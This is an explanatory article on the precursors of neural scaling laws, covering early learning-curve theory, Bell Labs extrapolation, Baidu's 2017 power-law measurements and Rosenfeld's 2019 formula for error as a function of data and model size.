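# The precursors of neural scaling laws, 2017 to 2019

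## What is a scaling law, and what was known about learning curves before 2017?

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's error from the amount of training data, the size of the network or the amount of computation used in training. The best-known examples come from OpenAI, which published a set for language models in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Other groups had already found parts of the same pattern. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Baidu, Google, Facebook, OpenAI and several universities measured the effects of increasing the size of networks and datasets, and a few of them concluded that growth alone would greatly advance the field. Critics disagreed. Researchers who worked on the safety of advanced AI had access to the same evidence, and people still dispute how much attention they paid to it.

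The regularity is older than deep learning. Physicists, statisticians and engineers were studying it as "learning curves" by the early 1990s, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the *loss*, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the field by Viering and Loog (2021), gives two common versions of loss, the squared difference between a predicted quantity and the true one, and a score that marks each answer right or wrong. Language models use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word or character that came next. If the model gave the right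 word a probability of one in four, its loss on that word is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). At one in two the loss is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorizing them. Researchers are therefore interested in its *generalization error*, the error on examples it did not train on, which they estimate using a held-out test set.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. It is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Scaling up the model increases training compute because each example needs more operations, and scaling up the data increases it because there are more examples to process.

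A *learning curve* plots generalization error against the number of training examples. Each point is a separate training run (ideally the average of several, on different random samples), so drawing the curve takes a lot of computation. A training curve follows a single run and shows the error falling as training proceeds. Viering and Loog warn that many researchers use "learning curve" for both. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt applied the term to training curves as early as 1958, in his analysis of the perceptron, an early neural network.

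### Why a power law makes a straight line

A *power law* has the form error = a × m^b, where m is the number of examples, a is a constant and b is the *exponent*. The exponent is negative when more data helps. Here is an invented case with b = −0.5:

| Training examples | Logarithm (base 10) | Error | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 40% | −0.4 |
| 4,000 | 3.6 | 20% | −0.7 |
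| 16,000 | 4.2 | 10% | −1.0 |
| 64,000 | 4.8 | 5% | −1.3 |

Each fourfold increase in data halves the error. On ordinary axes, these points form a curve that drops steeply and then seems to go flat, so a reader might decide that more data has stopped helping. On logarithmic axes, each step goes 0.6 to the right and 0.3 down, so the points form a straight line with a slope of −0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides of error = a × m^b gives log(error) = log(a) + b × log(m), the equation of a straight line whose slope is the exponent b.

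Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much more data is needed to halve the error. An exponent of −1 requires twice the data, −0.5 requires four times, −0.2 requires 32 times, and −0.1 requires 1,024 times.

Real tasks usually also have some *irreducible error* that more data cannot remove. Some speech is unintelligible, and no amount of text makes the next word fully predictable. This error adds a constant to the formula, error = a × m^b + c, so the line on logarithmic axes bends and levels off as it nears c. Over a narrow range of dataset sizes, it can be hard to tell a shallow slope from a curve that is starting to level off, which is a serious problem for extrapolation.

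Not every learning curve follows a power law. Some look exponential, and others show performance getting worse for a while as data is added. Viering and Loog reviewed the literature and concluded that learning curves have no universal shape.

### The slopes that theory predicted

Computer scientists first tried to prove how many examples a learner needs to guarantee a given accuracy, whatever the data look like. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 Baidu paper by Hestness, Narang and colleagues, surveys this work and finds that the guarantees take power-law form, but under assumptions often too strict for real applications. The bounds also tend to be too loose to be much help in predicting the error a network will actually make.

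Other theorists calculated the average error using statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) derived how the chance of a wrong decision on a new example falls as the number of training examples grows. They found that how it falls depends on whether the examples contain mistakes (noise) and on whether the machine always gives the same answer to the same input or answers partly at random.

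| Situation | Error falls as | Effect of four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, one correct setting of the parameters | a/t | A quarter of the error |
| No noise, a whole region of correct settings | a/t² | A sixteenth of the error |
| Noise, fixed answers | a/√t | Half the error |
| Noise, partly random answers | c + a/t | A quarter of the error above the floor c |

Shun-ichi Amari followed this with *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), which covers machines that learn a noiseless yes-or-no task. Whatever the machine's design, an entropy-based measure of its error approaches d/t, where d is the number of parameters and t is the number of training examples. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, d/t is 0.01.

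Taken at face value, d/t favors small networks, since doubling the parameters doubles the error. But the theorem holds in the limit of many examples, and deep learning later relied largely on models with more parameters than examples. The theory predicted the general shape of the learning curve correctly but gave no reason to think a larger network might do better.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found that networks with continuously varying parameters and smooth responses have learning curves that eventually follow a power law, but that other networks can jump from poor to perfect generalization. Extrapolating from small runs would miss such a jump.

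A reader of this literature in 2017 would mostly have expected exponents of −0.5 or −1. The Baidu team measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 and found no theory that explained them.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, describes a simple mechanism that can produce slopes this shallow. His learner either has mastered a situation or has not, and its error is the chance that the next situation is new. If 100 situations come up equally often and one encounter is enough to master each, the error falls exponentially, to 37% after 100 trials, 13% after 200, and almost zero after 1,000. If instead a few situations are common and a great many are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law, the learner keeps meeting new ones and the error also falls as a power law. The larger the share of the total that rare situations make up, the more slowly it falls.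 On this account, the slope reflects the data much more than the learner. The model is suggestive, but Novikov concedes that it leaves out generalization from one situation to another, which a neural network needs to be of much use.

### Extrapolation at Bell Labs

Training a new digit-reading network on the full database of 60,000 handwritten digits would take three weeks, so Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to use learning curves to predict which designs were worth training. In *Learning Curves*, they pointed out that training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best one can pick the wrong design, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best classifier at 10,000 examples is an inferior choice once the database exceeds 15,000.

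Their alternative used the training error as well as the test error. As the training set grows, test error falls toward a floor, a, while training error rises toward the same value because a larger set is harder to fit. They modelled test error as a + b/l^α and training error as a − b/l^α, where l is the size of the training set. Adding the two cancels the power laws and leaves 2a, twice the floor. Subtracting them cancels the floor and leaves 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. This avoids the problem of distinguishing a shallow slope from an approaching floor, at least when the two errors are symmetrical. They also describe a correction for cases where the amplitudes differ.

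Cortes and colleagues used runs on up to 2,560 examples to predict the learning curve of a simple linear classifier out to 15,360 examples, and the prediction was excellent. The harder test used a modified version of LeNet, an early network for reading digits. Training on 12,000 digits showed that the modified network would beat the original, but not by how much. They predicted from three data points that its test error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the original's. When they trained it on all 60,000, the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

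Three points and a fivefold extrapolation are weak evidence for a law, but later work used recognizably the same procedure of fitting a line to small runs, extending it, and then deciding whether to do the large run. The Bell Labs group also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, but knew of no theoretical explanation.

### More data or better algorithms?

Banko and Brill, at Microsoft Research, had a fixed amount of time to improve a grammar checker. Before spending it on better algorithms, they tested what happened when they gave existing ones far more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001).

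The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The training data needs no hand labeling, since any well-edited text already contains the right word. They assembled a billion words, a thousand times the largest corpus previously used for the problem, and trained four different algorithms on growing portions of it. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the corpus size. That is a weaker pattern than a power law, and it cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

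In their results for individual word pairs, increasing the data from a million words to a billion cut the error on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2% to 9.8%. Power laws through those endpoints would have exponents of about −0.16 and −0.09. Two points can't establish a power law, but the gains are far smaller than the theoretical exponent of −0.5 would have given.

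Banko and Brill recommended that their field put more effort into large training collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones, but they acknowledged that few tasks come with free labels. When they let their classifiers label extra text automatically, accuracy rose at first and then declined as they added more. The benefit of additional data therefore depended on its quality as well as its volume.

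In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They drew on Google's experience with large collections of text, including word-sequence counts from a trillion words of web pages. They supported the argument with examples and did not fit curves. In one example, a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did badly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions. They took this as a sign that many tasks have a threshold of sufficient data, which is a different idea from smooth improvement along a power law.

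The essay partly anticipated modern language models, and it is sometimes read as a forecast of them. Halevy and colleagues urged researchers to learn from unlabelled text because there is so much more of it than labelled text. But they had in mind huge tables of memorized phrases, and they distrusted abstract representations that a program learns for itself, as a neural network does.

### Deep Speech 2

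The nearest predecessor of the 2017 measurements also came from Baidu. *Deep Speech 2*, by Amodei, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, described the company's neural network for speech recognition in English and Mandarin in December 2015. Greg Diamos and Sharan Narang worked on both papers. To measure the effect of more data, the team trained a network of 68 million parameters on random portions of about 12,000 hours of English speech. They reported that the word error rate on a held-out set followed a power law, falling by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data.

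The last column below gives the slope between each row and the one above it, worked out from their figures.

| Hours of speech | Word error rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | −0.33 |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | −0.24 |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | −0.22 |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | −0.17 |

A true power law would cut the error by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in data. Here the first tenfold increase cut it by 53% and the second by 39%, so the 40% figure fits only the upper part of the range, and the line keeps getting shallower. Either an irreducible error or a network too small for the data would produce that bend. There is some reason to suspect the network, because the team held its size fixed in this experiment. *Deep Speech 2* also reports a separate test in which enlarging one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered the error from 10.59%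 to 7.78%. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed to enlarge the model along with the data.

Broadly, researchers in 2017 had good learning curves for single tasks, mostly measured with the model held fixed, and a theory whose predicted slopes looked too steep. Hestness and colleagues judged that the field had not yet settled whether power laws should hold across most of deep learning.

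### Main events, June 2017 to May 2020

- June 2017: Google researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind the later large language models.
- July 2017: A Google team trains image classifiers on 300 million images and reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the data.
- December 2017: Baidu publishes power-law learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.
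- May 2018: Facebook reports on image networks pretrained on billions of Instagram pictures.
- May 2018: OpenAI publishes "AI and Compute", its estimate of how fast the largest training runs have grown.
- June 2018: OpenAI releases GPT-1, with 117 million parameters.
- October 2018: Google releases the language model BERT, with up to 340 million parameters.
- December 2018: OpenAI publishes a method for predicting how far a training run can be spread over parallel machines.
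- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and at first withholds the full model.
- March 2019: Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, posts "The Bitter Lesson".
- September 2019: Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues publish a formula that predicts error from data and model size together.
- October 2019: Google releases T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters.
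- January 2020: OpenAI publishes its scaling laws for language models.
- February 2020: Microsoft announces Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, on a model with 175 billion parameters.

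## What did Baidu's 2017 experiments measure?

The Deep Speech 2 team had increased the data while holding the network fixed. Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu increased both together in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They wanted to know how quickly error falls when the network is always about the right size for its data. The experiments, which they published in December 2017, used roughly 50 years of time on GPUs, the graphics chips that train most neural networks. The longest single run took six weeks.

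### How they drew each curve

In the word-prediction experiment, for example, Baidu's researchers started with a type of network that had recently produced the best published results. They shuffled the training text so that any portion of it would resemble the whole, then took portions called shards, each about twice as large as the last. The shards ran from 0.1% to 40%, a 400-fold range, of the Billion Word Dataset, a standard collection of English text. The researchers scored every network on a validation set that didn't overlap with the shards.

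Then they looked for the right network size for each shard. They removed most regularization, the methods that stop a network from memorizing its training data, because it can reduce how much a network of a given size is able to learn. On the smallest shard they trained many small networks with different numbers of layers and different widths, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For the next shard they guessed a larger size, trained networks of around that size, and again kept the best. They often varied the training settings too, such as how far each step moves the parameters and how many examples it uses.

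Each shard contributes one point to a composite learning curve, which plots the error of the shard's best network against shard size on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line through the points is the curve's exponent. A second plot shows the size of the best network against shard size. Its slope is a size exponent, which measures how fast the network must grow as the data grows.

Hestness and colleagues first trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on German-to-English translation. As the training data grew, each network's error fell toward a floor, following a power law with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30. When they instead took the best network at each data size, the power law held over a longer range but had a shallower exponent, about −0.128. The exponents aren't directly comparable, since the first two describe only the error above a floor and the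 third describes all of it.

### The exponents

The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents by arithmetic.

| Task | Network | Error measure | Exponent | Size exponent | Doubling the data cuts error by | Data needed to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | not given | 8% | 225 times |
| Predicting words | LSTM | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 0.69 to 0.78 | 4% | 36,000 times |
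| Predicting words | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | −0.070 | 0.69 | 5% | 20,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet | Top-1 error | −0.309 | 0.573 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | −0.299 | not given | 19% | 10 times |
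| Speech recognition | Attention model | Wrong characters | −0.296 | not given | 19% | 10 times |

LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and recurrent highway networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward from earlier items. A token is a word or a piece of one. A ResNet is a deep image network with connections that skip over layers, and ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked label is wrong.

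All these slopes are shallower than the −0.5 that theory had suggested, and they vary widely. When the data doubles, the percentage drop in error is about four times as large for image classification as for word prediction.

Part of that variation comes from the choice of error measure. On ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues also recorded top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's first five guesses. That error had an exponent of −0.488, so halving it would take about four times the data, compared with nine times for top-1 error, even though the networks and photographs were the same. So it's only safe to use the table to compare how hard two tasks are if their rows use the same measure.

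The size exponents are all below 1, so the best network size grows more slowly than the amount of data. An LSTM that predicts words should have about five times the parameters when given ten times the text, and a ResNet should have slightly under four times as many when given ten times the photographs.

### Three regions of a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues divided a typical curve into three regions. In the *small data region*, the network has too little data to do better than guessing. Their ImageNet networks stayed near random guessing until they had about 25 photographs per category. In the *power-law region*, each new example helps and the points fall on a straight line. In the *irreducible error region*, the curve levels off because factors such as wrong labels prevent further improvement.

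The Baidu researchers observed the third region only in toy problems, so they could not say where any of the power laws for their real tasks would end.

The error of a network that is too small for its data also levels off, which can look like irreducible error. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A network with 87 million stayed near the trend up to much larger amounts of audio. Limited capacity therefore now looks like the likelier cause of the bend in the 2015 Deep Speech 2 results, although the larger Deep Speech 2 networks were also hard to train, and their error departed from the trend even when the team chose the size to suit the data.

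### What it would cost to halve the error

If we ignore irreducible error, halving a word-prediction model's loss would take roughly 36,000 times as much data. At an exponent of −0.066, each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.066, or about 0.955, so halving the loss takes 1/0.066, or about 15 doublings. The largest shard was 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, so starting from there would require more than 14,000 times as much data as the full dataset contains.

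The network also has to grow. With a size exponent of 0.69, it needs 36,000^0.69, or about 1,400, times as many parameters. If training compute is proportional to data times parameters, training takes about 50 million times as much compute.

Halving ImageNet top-1 error takes about nine times as many images and under four times as many parameters, which together require roughly 34 times the compute. An image-recognition company could afford that in 2017, but the corresponding increase for language modeling was far beyond anyone's budget.

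The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models, because halving a cross-entropy loss is a much greater improvement than halving an error rate. A loss of 4 corresponds to giving the right word a typical probability of about 1 in 55, and a loss of 2 to about 1 in 7. Irreducible error may even make halving the loss impossible, but much smaller reductions can still be valuable.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the exponent. Hestness and colleagues give −0.0656 for both kinds of word model in their discussion, but −0.070 for the recurrent highway network in their summary table. That difference changes the loss by less than 3% over the range they tested, but it reduces the estimated data needed to halve the loss from 36,000 times as much to 20,000 times as much.

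### How far to trust the fits

The word and character results are the strongest, with smooth lines over 400-fold ranges of data. The others are weaker. The translation exponent of −0.128 is a projection, because the larger networks had already begun to deviate from the line. The ImageNet shards ranged from one to 800 photographs per category, but the power law began only at about 25, so that line covers a 32-fold range.

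In several domains, the biggest networks trained on the biggest shards did worse than the power-law line predicted. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to training difficulties. Increasing the batch size and learning rate of the large language models closed much of the gap, which gave their explanation some support. The tuned word models still ended up "at or just above" the line, and the team expected more tuning to bring them down to it. But if every departure from a power law counts as a sign of bad tuning, no result could be evidence against the power law. Their explanation was probably right in this case, but the upper ends of the curves are less certain than the straight lines make them look.

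The composite fits have no floor, or term for irreducible loss, and this matters more for later comparisons. If a loss has an irreducible part, the slope on logarithmic axes equals the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If half the loss is irreducible, a true exponent of −0.2 would look like −0.1. Researchers who subtract a floor before fitting therefore get steeper exponents than those who don't, even from the same runs.

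Hestness and colleagues also never fitted error against training compute, although they knew how error fell and how the best network size grew with more data. For each shard of data, they chose the network size that gave the lowest error, regardless of how much compute it needed. With a fixed compute budget, a smaller network trained on more data might do better. OpenAI researchers studied this tradeoff in a 2020 paper.

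### What the authors thought it was for

The first use the Baidu researchers proposed for the line was debugging. If error stops following the line as the data grows, something has probably gone wrong with the training. They had found their own tuning problems this way.

The second was budgeting. A company could extend the line to its target accuracy, estimate how much data and how large a network it would need, and decide whether the result was worth the price. If people do better than the model with the same information, the error can probably still be reduced, and more data may help.

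The third was hardware design. Designers could estimate how much a faster chip would improve accuracy in each field, and whether a new type of network was worth supporting. Hestness and colleagues also argued that shortcuts such as low-precision arithmetic might be worthwhile. These can reduce accuracy by up to 20%, but they speed up training, which would let developers train larger networks on more data. The amount of data needed to make up the loss varies widely by field. By the paper's exponents, undoing a 20% rise in error would take about 1.8 times the data on ImageNet and about 16 times for word prediction.

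The Baidu researchers' boldest suggestion was to compare network designs on small datasets and scale up only the best one. Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs had warned against this in 1993 because learning curves can cross. Curves that form straight lines with the same slope on logarithmic axes don't cross, so the suggestion depends on the paper's most disputed claim, that better designs lower the curve without changing its slope.

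### Do better designs change the slope?

The 2017 evidence for a fixed slope came from a few comparisons. For word prediction, LSTMs with two and four layers had the same exponent, and recurrent highway networks had nearly the same one. For character prediction, Hestness and colleagues compared two optimizers, the rules for updating the parameters at each training step. Plain stochastic gradient descent gave an exponent of −0.0936, and Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter, gave −0.0954. Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout. The two speech networks also had matching exponents.

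Both networks in each language comparison were recurrent, and Hestness and colleagues tested no transformers, which Google had introduced six months earlier. The claim also concerns how error changes with the amount of data. The exponents for model size did change with the design. Character models trained with Adam needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters as those trained with plain gradient descent, and their size exponent was 0.92 instead of 0.78. Hestness and colleagues worded the claim fairly carefully, writing that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent."

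In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran a close equivalent of the original test for machine translation. They compared a standard transformer with a simpler transformer and with a hybrid that was part LSTM. They also filtered the training data and added random noise to it. The data exponents hardly changed, which supports the 2017 claim and extends it to moderate differences in data quality.

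The clearest exceptions to the pattern of fixed slopes come from chemistry, where networks predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it and the energy stays the same. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, but an *equivariant* network has it built in. *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (2021) reports that equivariant networks "break this pattern". In its experiments, switching off the features that carry directions changed the slope.

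Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, ran a larger test on 34 million molecules. Across four architectures, the data exponents ranged in size from 0.31 to 0.75, and they were larger for networks with more of the symmetry built in. Halving the error takes about nine times the data at 0.31 and about two and a half times at 0.75. Penalizing an ordinary network for breaking the symmetry did not give the same benefit. These results are hard to explain as a mere shift of the curve, but they come from a field where the designer knows an exact physical law that the answers must obey, and nobody has a comparable law for English.

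In language modeling, the move from LSTMs to transformers is the one strong candidate for a change of slope. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same web text, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted the remaining loss against compute.

| Network | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
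|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Early-style transformer | −0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | −0.093 | 1,700 times |

Because of these slopes, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By contrast, removing four later improvements to the transformer all at once barely changed the slope, and switching from Adam to plain gradient descent also made little difference.

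The LSTM result should be treated with some caution, because the networks had at most 29 million parameters and researchers have spent years learning to tune transformers at scale but very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Extrapolation also magnifies any error in the scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements they considered had made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, that estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also measured how performance scales with compute, so the result doesn't strictly contradict a claim about data. Even so, it undermines the advice to choose designs on small datasets, because a laboratory that compared the two networks only at the smallest scale would have greatly underestimated the transformer.

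### Optimizers and data

Recent work on optimizers mostly supports the 2017 claim, at least for language models. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compares AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, with a newer optimizer called Muon and a modified Muon. All three had compute exponents with a magnitude of about 0.05. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified Muon, so both versions of Muon lowered the loss curve without making it steeper.

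*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) fitted separate exponents for network size and data. With Muon, the loss fell faster than with AdamW as the network grew (0.186 against 0.156) but more slowly as the data grew (0.207 against 0.280). The fitted formula predicts that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses differ by only about 0.002, which is less than the errors of the fits (0.003 and 0.005), so the crossing could easily be an artifact.

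The strongest evidence that optimizers matter comes from a simplified model. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied a network whose internal features are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the final layer. Plain gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weak ones very late. In their experiments, methods that even out these learning speeds had a scaling exponent of about 0.31, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent. However, they stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps, while the best method solved the problem directly. Gradient descent should normally reach the same solution in a linear problem like this one if it runs long enough, so the difference may partly reflect unfinished training. They leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

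Hestness and colleagues thought that steepening the curve might require changing the data, and suggested filtering it or generating more. The results so far are mixed. In translation experiments by Bansal and colleagues, filtering had little effect, and *back-translation*, which uses a machine to produce one side of each sentence pair, made the exponent significantly worse. But *Beyond neural scaling laws*, a 2022 paper by Sorscher and colleagues, reported that error can fall faster than any power law if a good enough rule chooses which examples to keep. Gundlach and colleagues note that the practical differences are usually modest, with most of the older web datasets in one large comparison falling within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency.

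### Why the slopes are what they are

Baidu's researchers offered no theory to explain the exponents in their paper, but they guessed that the exponents depend on the structure of each problem. Researchers now have several competing explanations.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the cause lies in the text. Earlier words help predict the next one, but distant words are only weakly related to it. In their account, a small dataset contains too much random noise for a network to detect those weak relations. As the dataset grows, the noise shrinks, and the network can use words further back.

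Two measurements of the text then determine the slope. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls toward its minimum as n^−γ. Sampling noise in a dataset of P tokens is proportional to P^(−1/2). Setting the correlation equal to the noise gives the greatest distance the network can use, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). Substituting that distance for n in the uncertainty formula gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

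With invented values of β = 1 and γ = 0.3, a hundred times more text lets the network use context from ten times further back, which halves the reducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the real values in a collection of simple stories and in Wikipedia articles, and the predicted slopes matched those of transformers trained on each. They had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, because counting every long sequence of words directly is impractical. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns what it can from the text within its usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail this condition, so on their account the text determines the slope only when the architecture is good enough.

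Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue almost the reverse, that the exponents of current language models come from general features of how the networks work, and that the data and design details affect only the height of the curve. In their account, reducible loss has three parts. The first is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. The second is inversely proportional to the network's width, because the concepts it stores interfere with each other less in a wider network. The third is inversely proportional to its depth, because more layers average out their errors.

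This is a stronger version of the 2017 claim, and Baidu's numbers appear to contradict it. If each example is used once, training time grows with the data, so the theory implies a data exponent of about −0.33, five times as steep as Baidu's −0.066. Liu and Gore subtract the irreducible loss and Baidu did not, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. For a true exponent of −0.33 to look like −0.066 at the largest shard, four-fifths of the loss there would have to be irreducible. The slope at the smallest shard would then have been about −0.22, and the line would have bent obviously, but Baidu reported a straight one.

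A direct way to choose between the theories is to change the data and see whether the exponent changes. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov did this by training transformers on progressively simpler imitations of language, down to text in which each word depends only on the one before it. The exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler, which is hard to reconcile with fixed exponents. But they also found power laws when training on artificial sequences whose correlations contain no power law. Rare patterns with a heavy-tailed distribution, which Michaud and colleagues proposed as the cause in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), therefore cannot be the only cause. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the exponents depend both on how common rare patterns are in the data and on the order in which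 the model learns them. If that is right, pruning the data or reordering the examples could steepen the curve, as Hestness and colleagues had hoped.

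## Did later studies turn the pattern into a method of prediction?

Baidu's 2017 results were hard to use for planning. To plot each point on a learning curve, the team searched for the best network at that data size, which meant doing most of the compute-heavy runs that a prediction should make unnecessary. The curves also applied only to networks already matched to their data, so they were little help to someone with a fixed dataset or a fixed network.

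### One formula for data and model size

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues dropped the search. They chose a rule in advance for growing each network, usually by widening its layers, and kept every other training setting the same at all sizes. Then they trained a network at each combination of network size and data size.

With the dataset fixed, a larger network cut the error along a power law until the error leveled off, at a height that depended on the amount of data. With the network fixed, more data did the same, and the height depended on the size of the network. A simple sum has both properties:

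error = a × n^−α + b × p^−β + c

Here n is the number of training examples and p is the number of parameters. The first term is the error from having too little data, the second is the error from having too small a network, and c is the irreducible error.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that the three terms are 20, 10 and 5 percentage points, for a total error of 35%. Quadrupling the data halves the first term and lowers the total error to 25%, while quadrupling the parameters instead halves the second term and lowers the total only to 30%. With the original amount of data, even an infinitely large network would still have an error of 25%.

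At very small sizes the sum exceeds the error of random guessing, which makes no sense. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put it inside a second function. The predicted error is e × s/√(s² + η²), where s is the sum, e is the error of random guessing and η is a fitted constant. This is close to e when s is much larger than η, and close to a constant multiple of s when s is much smaller, so there the prediction follows the power laws. They admit choosing this function for convenience.

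They tested the formula on six image collections, from 5,640 pictures of textures to ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, and on three text collections of between 0.9 million and 100 million words. For each collection they had 42 to 49 combinations of network and data, and at most six constants to fit. On combinations left out of the fit, predictions deviated from the measured error by under 1% on average, with a standard deviation under 5%. The standard deviation matters more, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average.

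To test extrapolation, which is harder, the researchers fitted the formula on ImageNet using only networks with up to 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on up to 1/8 of the photographs. The largest of these runs needs about 1/128 of the compute of the full-sized run. Predictions for the larger combinations were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. The text result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, since cross-entropy changes less in percentage terms than an error rate does.

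The formula also gives a way to divide a compute budget, which the 2017 paper lacked. If compute is proportional to n × p, a given error takes the least compute when α times the data term equals β times the network term. In the invented example, the data term falls from 20 points to 15 and the network term rises from 10 to 15. This takes 1.78 times the data and 0.44 times the parameters, and reaches the same 35% error with about 21% less compute. Rosenfeld and colleagues presented this rule as an implication of the formula, not as a measurement.

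The method had clear limits. Each new task or type of network would need a new set of small runs, and runs that barely beat guessing are useless for the fit. The largest network tested had about 45 million parameters, while GPT-2, released the same year, had 1.5 billion. The error floor it fits is also not necessarily the lowest achievable error. For his MIT thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld had one network label a set of images and trained others to copy it. The labels contained no noise, and the larger networks could in principle have copied the first perfectly, but their error still leveled off.

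### What the target accuracies would cost

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, three members of the 2017 Baidu team, used their learning curves to work back from the accuracy that developers would like to the data, network and hardware needed to reach it. They took the targets from experts and from estimates of irreducible error. Their language targets were close to the limits that Claude Shannon had estimated for English in 1951.

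For word prediction, the best published loss was 3.37 and the target was 2.48, so the loss had to shrink by a factor of 1.36. At Baidu's exponent of −0.066, that takes 1.36^(1/0.066), or about 100 times the data. With a size exponent of 0.68, the network grows by 100^0.68, or about 23 times. To estimate compute, the team profiled real training runs and found that the operations per example grow in proportion to the number of parameters. They then estimated how long one pass through the data would take on a single chip similar to Nvidia's V100 but with unlimited memory.

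| Task | Best published result and target | Data needed | Parameters needed | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word | 77 billion words (100 times) | 23.8 billion (23 times) | 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character | 3.4 trillion characters (971 times) | 146 billion (456 times) | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% to 12% wrong word pieces | 97 billion word pieces (750 times) | 18.9 billion (90 times) | 44 years |
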